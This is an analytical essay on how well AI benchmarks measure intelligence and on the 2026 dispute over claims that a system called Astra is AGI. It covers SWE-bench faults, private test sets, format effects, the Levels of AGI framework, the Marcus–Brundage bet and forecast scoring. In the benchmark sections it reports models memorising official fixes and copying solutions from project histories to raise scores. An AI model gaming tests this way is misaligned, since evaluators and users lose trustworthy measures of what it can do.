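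Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability and its parts, keep other skills out of the test, sample from the whole range of relevant tasks, and disclose the weaknesses of any questions they reuse. They also recommend checking for contamination, comparing systems statistically, studying the errors, and explaining why a good score matters. Studying the errors seems especially useful for claims about intelligence. For example, if a system fails mathematics problems mainly because it misreads them, the benchmark partly tests reading.

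The review describes GSM8K as generally valid for school mathematics, but calls for more clarity from anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that AI companies now cite.

### Wrong marks and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems. After the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, the company reviewed problems that models were still failing. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't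 solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the description. In one case the hidden test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that were not in the description.

About 82 of the problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A programmer who solved all the others but none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best score of 80.9 was therefore close to the most a system could be expected to score without cheating, and a score well above 84 would have been suspicious.

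GPT-5.2's results had already given some reason to suspect memorization. It solved 31 problems, worth about six points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini could do so from only a problem's identification number. A faulty problem can therefore lower the score of a system that works out a good solution and raise the score of one that has memorized the official solution.

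OpenAI advised everyone to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It competes on the benchmark, so it is not a neutral judge, but a separate audit, *swe bench pro is even worse*, also found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

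Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores, because the tests check too little and so pass incomplete fixes. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks. About a quarter of the tasks have faults that should lower scores instead, such as missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of these would score at most about 75 per cent. The best models scored higher, so they must have passed some of them, and they may have either guessed or known what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. How evaluators treat such behaviour can greatly change a model's result, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

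Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in the benchmark's problems. When an answer key is wrong, a system that answers correctly gets no credit.

### What happened when the questions became private

Contamination is harder when outsiders can't see the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its Intelligence Index to prevent gaming. Version 5 followed on 28 October. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, private questions or hidden answers now account for 60 per cent of the index's weight. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12.

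IT之家 concludes that the new version removed score inflation that developers had achieved by optimising for public questions. This may be partly right, but Artificial Analysis also changed the kind of work it tests, giving much more weight to long practical tasks. One of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions that Artificial Analysis lists as not private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37. If public questions had been the open models' main advantage, they would probably have done comparatively well on this test.

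A cleaner experiment keeps the task the same and replaces only the questions. Researchers have done this with GSM8K. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on the new, similar questions, and they think contamination is the likely cause.

### Small changes of format

Even without contamination, a score may not carry over to new conditions. When a person does well on a reasoning test, we can reasonably expect her to do well on a reworded version, just as someone who can work out the price of six apples can work out the price of six pears. We know much less about how a language model got its answer, and its developers may have chosen their methods because they raised scores on that benchmark. Bean and colleagues recommend testing language models on several phrasings of the same question, because small changes in a prompt can change their answers.

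Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied how test format affects model rankings across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the quality it is supposed to measure, ranked the models on each benchmark, and compared the rankings. The multiple-choice version of one benchmark, SGBench, is supposed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Its ranking resembled those from other multiple-choice tests, whatever their subject, more than those from refusal tests in which models write a reply and another model marks it. Picking the right response from a list seems to be a different skill from writing one.

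The effect appears across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Among these tests, a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Desai and colleagues also compared some of their rankings with earlier ones from HELM, a large benchmarking project. HELM had shown models a few worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues showed them none. The two sets of rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four benchmarks with short written answers, the correlation was only 0.25. The comparison covered just three models, so one model changing places could have had a large effect on the correlations.

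The overall findings were similar for models from before and after October 2024, so the problem isn't limited to early models. The findings don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 are still so sensitive to format. Claude Opus 5's modest gains on Ning's unfamiliar games suggest that applying an ability in new conditions is still difficult for at least some of them.

### People, time, tools and attempts

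Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a human comparison. Where there is one, the result depends heavily on which people were tested. Requiring a system to beat the best person tested does not solve this problem, because a larger sample will usually contain someone better. Burnell and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty in a maximum score is difficult to estimate.

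Giving people and machines equal time doesn't make a comparison fair, because the amount of computation a machine can do in an hour depends on how many chips it uses. A model's nearest equivalent to a time limit is its effort setting, which determines how long it reasons. According to IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the Intelligence Index rose by 23 points between the low and maximum settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. People also do better with unlimited time than with five minutes, so comparing a model at maximum effort with people in a hurry shows very little.

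Attempts are easier to compare. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent:

| What counts as success | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| The first attempt is right | 30 |
| At least one of five attempts is right | 83 |
| All five attempts are right | 0.2 |

All three are legitimate measures of the same system. Artificial Analysis generally uses the first, but on one test of data analysis it gives credit only when all five attempts succeed. If the people in a comparison had one attempt, the 30 per cent is the fair figure to compare with theirs. The 83 per cent is relevant to someone who can easily tell which of the five answers is right.

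Whether a test should allow tools depends on the claim it is meant to support. Burnell and colleagues imagine testing a system's memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search, and if the people taking the test can't, the comparison is also unfair. Giving both sides a search engine would make the comparison fair, but the test still wouldn't measure memory.

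### The model or the system

Testing a whole system risks crediting the model with what its tools do, as in the calculator comparison by Burnell and colleagues. One reason they give for testing whole systems anyway is that the human brain also has modules.

This comparison with the brain is only partly convincing. A person brings her whole brain to every task, whereas engineers can build a harness for a single benchmark and discard it afterwards. But we can't simply subtract the engineers' contribution, because they made the model too.

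It seems more useful to test whether the same harness also helps on other tasks. The harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 on one ARC-AGI-3 game did not help on another, so most of the credit for the gains belongs to the people who built the harness. The adapter that raised Astra's score preserves the model's reasoning, which is useful in any long task, so it is reasonable to count the adapter as part of the system.

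A calculator also carries over to new problems, since it helps with any sum. So an employer who needs the accounts done should judge the person and the calculator together, while a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands long division should take the calculator away. A claim about what AI can do for its users is like the employer's question, and a claim about a model's own abilities is more like the teacher's.

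### Should we measure generality instead?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid many of these disputes by no longer measuring intelligence. They argue that the concept has no stable definition and that scores on tests such as ARC-AGI do little to predict which models people prefer or which do well at practical tasks. They distinguish three assumptions that evaluators make. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well at many tasks, stability that some fixed set of tasks is enough to measure ability, and realism that a hidden property called intelligence explains success. They want to keep only generality, which they define as a model's average performance over tasks drawn from an environment Q:

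generality of M = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, between 0 and 1. The formula closely resembles Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, which also averages performance over many environments. The main difference is that Legg and Hutter specify how much each environment counts, while Dhar and colleagues leave this to whoever chooses Q. They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but people who disagree about intelligence will also disagree about what the sample should represent.

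In a thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The first engineer succeeds partly because she knew the full list of sports, however, and a realist about general intelligence would dispute the example's premise that no single ability could serve for all three.

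Dhar and colleagues then object that an average hides too much, since one model may fail only easy tasks and another only hard ones. This is a good objection, but it applies to their own definition. They propose a second measure, adapted from work by Hernández-Orallo and others. It uses ψ(h), the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and the average difficulty h̄ of the tasks that the model succeeds at:

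S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1/S

S is meant to be small when a model does all the easier tasks and then fails cleanly as they get harder. Unfortunately, it is also small when a model can do hardly anything. In these invented cases, each system fails every task beyond the stated difficulty:

| System | S² | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Does every task up to difficulty 4 | 5.33 | 0.43 |
| Does every task up to difficulty 1 | 0.083 | 3.5 |
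| Does 1 per cent of tasks up to difficulty 1 | 0.00083 | 35 |

The worst system gets the highest generality score. Reporting a measure of task difficulty alongside the score would help, but it would defeat the purpose of the proposal, which was to make generality enough on its own. Someone must also decide what makes a task difficult, and the time it takes a person is not always an adequate measure, as the Remote Labor Index showed.

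Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem that testing a model on n tasks instead of one shrinks the bound on the error in estimating its performance on related tasks by a factor of about √n, so four tasks roughly halve the bound. This is a reason to use many tasks, though not to give up the word "intelligence". It applies only if evaluators draw the tasks at random from the environment they care about, which few benchmark designers do.

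If a company dropped the word "intelligence" and said "our model averaged 70 per cent on these tasks", others could check the claim. But people want to know how a system will do at work that nobody has tested, and an average is a poor guide when that work differs from the tasks in the sample. If some common ability explains a system's successes, there is more reason to expect the system to succeed at other work. Whether language models have such an ability is an open question, and dropping the word would not settle it.

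### When many imperfect tests agree

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and reply that no single test has to be sound if many tests, each with different faults, give the same result. Suppose a system with some ability passes a given test 90 per cent of the time, and one without it passes 30 per cent of the time by a shortcut. One pass triples the odds that the system has the ability, which raises an initial probability of 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Five passes, if the shortcuts are unrelated, multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to 96 per cent. But if one shortcut is enough for all five tests, the five passes are no stronger evidence than the first alone, and the probability stays at 25 per cent.

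Desai and colleagues provide some evidence for this defence, because their reasoning benchmarks ranked the systems consistently, and so did their knowledge benchmarks. But the reasoning rankings often agreed with the knowledge rankings about as well as with each other. The researchers found the same pattern in individual answers when they compared two statistical models for each pair of benchmarks. One assumed that each system had a single ability across both benchmarks, and the other assumed a separate ability for each. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge, assuming separate abilities hardly improved the predictions.

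For contrast, they looked at tests of refusal and over-refusal, where models that are good at rejecting harmful requests tend to reject harmless ones too. On these tests, the separate abilities improved the predictions almost six times as much. So the method can separate two qualities when the benchmarks measure them differently.

Agreement between benchmark scores can even show that a benchmark has the wrong name. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores agree more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

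The defence therefore best supports the modest conclusion that a model is probably more capable overall than its rivals if it leads on many tests with different formats, different sources and private questions. It is much harder to show that the lead comes from reasoning and not from knowledge or size. Because Desai and colleagues compared rankings, which don't measure how capable each model is, their results can't show that even the top model has reached the human level.

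## The claim that general intelligence has arrived, premise by premise

Some people go further than benchmark scores can take them and say that a machine now has general intelligence. As an argument, the claim looks like this:

1. General intelligence is D.
2. Any system that reaches threshold H has D.
3. This system reaches H.
4. So a machine has general intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise is partly a choice about how to use a word. No experiment can refute it, though D may be so far from what people usually mean by the word that the conclusion is uninteresting. The second premise is about construct validity, and only the third is about what the machine did.

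The strength of the conclusion also depends on the definition D. If D is the ability to attempt an open-ended range of tasks, a minister who hears that AGI has arrived has no reason yet to expect mass unemployment, though she would if D were the definition in OpenAI's charter. It is easy to establish the claim with a weak definition and then draw conclusions that follow only from a strong one.

### The cases for yes

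Blaise Agüera y Arcas made his case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford. Their D is generality, and their evidence was that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, such abilities don't all depend on language, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning as cleanly, and that they can use other software where they are weak.

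The third premise is hardly in dispute, because one can ask these models for almost anything. But they may fail at what they are asked to do, just as a pupil can sit every exam the school sets and fail them all. Most people would want H to include some level of success.

In the *Nature* essay that Feser attacked, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) do set a level for general intelligence. They assume that people have it, and they don't require a machine to exceed human ability. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for evidence in three tiers. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, including gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary science,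 which few people ever produce. They hold that the best language models have passed the first two tiers. Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

This is the most careful of the affirmative cases, because it states its evidence and requires more of it than we require of one another. Its weak point is the second premise. The tiers mostly cover things that language models do well, and neither of the first two, as Johnson describes them, tests whether a system can retain what it learnt a week earlier.

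*Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details but objects more to the question the essay addresses. It also criticizes the essay for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. If human-level intelligence is a bundle of loosely related abilities, the answer may differ from one ability to another.

Jensen Huang's claim in the spring had a much lower threshold. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that "we've achieved AGI" and then added, as Fortune (2026) reports, that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said the business had to stay at that value forever. According to R&D World, Huang had in mind an agent whose app goes viral and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

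Huang's threshold is clear, but it is a strange test of general intelligence. If a million agents each launched an app, one might catch on by luck, and most intelligent people never start a company worth close to a billion dollars. Huang also had no example of a system that met the threshold in March. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the analyst Gil Luria still called such a business "a hypothetical" in September. Huang's post about Astra that month did not mention the billion dollars.

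Greg Brockman also came closest to a definition in the spring, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and that within a couple of years AI would still be uneven, but its minimum ability would cover almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He was less specific by September, when he recalled in his Stratechery interview that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI, and said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but Business Standard notes that the company made no formal claim of it in its launch materials.

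Those materials do allow a rough check against Brockman's floor. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate workflows with many steps. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't say how Astra compares with an office worker. But a model with these scores doesn't seem to meet Brockman's floor for almost everything people do on a computer.

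### Levels instead of a line

The best-known attempt to get away from a yes-or-no threshold is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
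| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"General" here means able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues thought level 2 was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

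Some apparent contradictions disappear once people say which level in the table they mean by "AGI." If Agüera y Arcas means level 1 when he says that AGI arrived with the first language models, someone who means level 2 can deny that it has arrived at all and still accept everything he says about those models. They would then have to discuss which level Astra falls under, which is a better question than whether it is "really" AGI.

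Performance has five levels, but generality has only two, narrow and general. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental task and a system counts as general if it can do more than half of them.

| System | Kinds of task it can do | Performance on those | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50th percentile | Competent AGI |
| B | 55 | 90th percentile | Expert AGI |
| C | 45 | 90th percentile | Expert narrow AI |

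B and C are nearly alike but fall in different columns, and A gets a lower rating than B despite being much broader. Morris and her colleagues removed the cutoff for performance, but their scheme still has one for generality.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also grade generality, along with an agent's autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, using several grades for each. On a scale like that, B and C would be next to each other, well below A. But grading doesn't settle how to count tasks. If we split mathematics into twenty kinds of task and leave cookery as one, a system good at mathematics will look very general. A graded scale also doesn't settle which grade deserves the name AGI, though that may be an advantage.

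### Approximation and redefinition

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the *Nature* essay by disputing the first two premises. Against the second, they argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a machine that approximates intelligent behaviour may not have intelligence. They cite a 1964 psychology experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, though nobody infers from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

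They also cite a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

Both examples are good reasons to distrust a single test, but less clearly reasons to look past behaviour altogether. We would discover the pigeons' limits by giving them other tasks, and the researchers discovered that the models were overconfident by seeing how they behaved on hard cases. A defender of the *Nature* essay can accept both examples and ask for more varied tests.

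Quattrociocchi and colleagues dispute the first premise. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the standard. They say this meaning was stable for many years, but that others have since weakened it to high benchmark scores or economically useful work, often alongside growing commercial incentives.

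This history is oversimplified. Gubrud's 1997 definition already covered operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence, so defining AGI by the work it can do is not a recent corruption. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, which makes them hard to cite in support of an argument about underlying processes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger case about novelty, because Goertzel's 2007 book did require AGI to learn to solve new problems, and a claimant who relies on old, public benchmarks hasn't shown that a system can do this.

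They add economic evidence that they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. But a highly intelligent person who lives as a hermit also adds nothing to productivity. The figures count against claims that define intelligence by work, but Chen and colleagues don't define it that way.

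The affirmative side mainly answers that its critics judge machines unfairly. Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require many of the qualities we associate with human thought. An unsigned page of extracts from their essay, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), includes their complaint about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved, which they call dogma rather than science. The complaint is fair against anyone who won't say what would change their mind, but Marcus has said what would change his, in a bet described below.

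### Creativity, learning and efficiency

Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach dispute the first premise by asking for more in D. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark.

Mathematics is the obvious place to look for one. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. But the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, and that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. The third premise is about one system, and Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems did together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November has a similar problem, because a mathematician and Claude produced it together.

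The objection about learning is that a model stops learning after training. The Stratechery interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might need a model that learns continuously, while current agents rely on writing things down. Brockman replied that this confuses the ability with how engineers build it. He cares whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and considers it a detail whether it stores what it learns in its parameters or on a scratchpad. He said that scratchpads go "unreasonably far".

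Brockman seems right about the principle, since if a person with no lasting memory did a job well from a notebook, we'd judge her by the job. But some learning is hard to put into notes. A violinist can write down what her teacher said and still need years of practice, and an apprentice learns much that nobody could dictate. Researchers could test whether a system with a scratchpad improves over months as an apprentice does, but a launch-day benchmark doesn't test this.

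Bach objects that an intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet, or vast computing power for simple queries. Cost figures from ARC Prize give him some support. It paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost roughly 27 times as much per game. Agüera y Arcas can accept all of this, since efficiency isn't part of his D.

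ARC Prize rejects the second premise when H is a perfect score on its own test. The test's games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. The foundation also says a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short. According to The Next Web (2026), co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI wasn't there yet. This is more cautious than saying Astra isn't AGI, and it fits what the foundation knows.

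### What nobody had tested

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed. It began by admitting that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its list includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the anytime test of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, ARC-AGI, *Levels of AGI*, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

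OpenAI and ARC Prize had supplied results on reasoning, computer use, programming, science and professional work. The Society reports that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Even for the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by originating something that its designers can't explain by pointing to how they built it.

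Astra would presumably do at least as well in conversation as its predecessors, although the persona prompts showed how much the results depend on instructions. A language model would need a robot to attempt physical tests such as making coffee. *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks, so the missing result doesn't matter under its definition. LeCun would say it matters a great deal, since he keeps asking when a machine will drive like a teenager.

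Some of the available evidence was less impressive than the launch suggested. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also ranked below Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

OpenAI also changed some figures. It cut Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent after the launch, then changed it back. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, while the live page gave 99.9. Both numbers could have come from ARC Prize's results, in which Astra scored 98.6 per cent at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 two settings lower. The difference is trivial here, but a company that can choose the best of several settings after seeing the results will tend to report slightly better performance than its customers get.

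### Ten tasks and a bar of eight

In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made their ten tasks and bar of eight the terms of a bet. In the order of their list, four tasks are for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people alive:

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot |
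| | Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
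| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems don't count. For the last task, the AI must succeed on all 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics.

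This is a real threshold, fixed in advance, with a procedure for settling disputes. It is also very high, since almost nobody alive could do eight of the ten tasks. Four of the ten are in the top group, so a system that does eight must do at least two of those four. For example, it might have to write prize-winning books and formalise any proof it is given.

That doesn't make it a bad test, because Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of generality. Failure can't be strong evidence against it, since nearly every human fails. According to a forum discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said before he could assess Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the tasks. If he is right that Astra can do one or two, it hasn't passed the test, but it could still have general intelligence in the sense that an ordinary adult does.

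The first four tasks would be a more useful test of that. An ordinary adult can do most of them, though perhaps not write obituaries of *New York Times* quality. Evidence that Astra couldn't follow a film would therefore be a good argument against Huang.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He is probably right, and one such gap would refute the claim he is disputing, that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. But it wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence on a less demanding definition.

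### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the criteria for intelligence. Musser says AI researchers redrew the boundary to exclude machines after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots arrived. He says the companies are now trying to erase that boundary.

Changing a test for intelligence is fair if the definition stays the same. Suppose someone in 1980 thought that intelligence was flexible problem-solving, and that only a flexible problem-solver could play great chess. Deep Blue then played great chess without being a flexible problem-solver, so her second belief was false. She should admit her mistake and give up chess as a test, but she needn't conclude that Deep Blue is intelligent. She is moving the goalposts only if she would have dropped any test that a machine passed.

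Forrester accuses Marcus of this kind of shift, saying that he helped write the definition behind the AGI Score and then switched to the ten harder tasks when Huang made his claim. The dates don't support this, because Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks in 2024, drawing on Marcus's earlier lists, and the AGI Score came out in October 2025. Forrester could fairly complain that Marcus has two standards and cited the harder one. But the easier one wouldn't obviously have helped Huang, since it requires a score of 100 per cent and Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed no score for Astra's generation of models.

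OpenAI's standard for AGI has loosened over time, though not steadily. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* identifies three standards: valuable work in the charter, $100 billion of profit in the reported contract with Microsoft, and Brockman's personal judgment at the briefing. It concedes that none replaced another, since the charter's wording hasn't changed. More pointedly, it notes that OpenAI welcomed the AGI era but left GDPval, the closest thing it has to a test of the charter's standard, out of both the launch announcement and the system card. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on it.

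Choosing the standard after the results are in has the same effect as being allowed several attempts. A model that would probably fail any one definition may still have a good chance of meeting at least one of five, and a claimant can then call that one the definition of AGI. A sceptic with five objections can likewise choose whichever one still holds. Naming D and H before the test prevents both problems. Marcus and Brundage did this, and neither Huang nor Brockman did in September.

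### Who gains

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips, and OpenAI sells the model. Roytburg reports that when markets opened after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent; shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2 per cent; and shares in Nvidia fell 2 per cent. Luria attributed the gains to Astra putting OpenAI back ahead of its rivals, which would explain them whether or not Astra is AGI.

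When reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, OpenAI had a strong reason to say it had done so, and Microsoft had a strong reason to check the claim. In September, Brockman told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". OpenAI now gains less by declaring AGI, but it also no longer has a partner with money at stake who would insist on proof.

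Sceptics have interests too, though none on the scale of Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $96 billion. Marcus writes books and a newsletter as a critic of generative AI, and he has long argued for hybrid systems made of specialised parts. Goertzel and Bach lead organisations with their own approaches to machine minds, which would look less necessary if a language model had already achieved general intelligence. ARC Prize exists to measure a gap between machines and people.

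Investors have a reason to judge AI's effects accurately, since they lose money if they are wrong. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about a point. He says Astra hardly moved them, and he cites a finding by two MIT economists that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors therefore don't seem to expect explosive growth soon. That is some evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived on a definition like the one in OpenAI's charter, under which machines would do most of the valuable work. It hardly counts against Agüera y Arcas's claim, because machines could be general in his sense for years without changing the growth rate.

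By November the argument had moved to newer systems and a stronger term, "superintelligence." Better systems strengthen the third premise. That could eventually be enough to persuade Ethan Mollick, who said only "almost" of Claude Fable 5.2, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the first premise.

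## How forecasts of other major technologies turned out

A claim that a machine will have general intelligence by a certain date is a technology forecast. The target dates of many twentieth-century forecasts about other technologies have passed, so we can check how often those forecasts came true and what the better ones had in common.

### How to grade a forecast

A forecast needs a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, though a grader who allowed a 5 per cent error would mark it right. Another example, a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases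 would be available in 2000, is too vague to grade. It was false if it meant one vaccine against all these diseases, but already true when it was made if it meant separate vaccines against several common ones.

When a forecaster gives a probability, we can grade her confidence too. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

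Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Suppose two people in 1967 had given these invented probabilities for three developments by 2000:

| Development | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites broadcast directly to homes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0 |
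| Businesses use computers everywhere | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| People can hibernate for months | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.10** | | **0.27** |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three but scored worse overall than someone who said 50 per cent each time. Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of something can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70 per cent, which is better than the 0.30 she can expect if she says 100, because lower scores are better.

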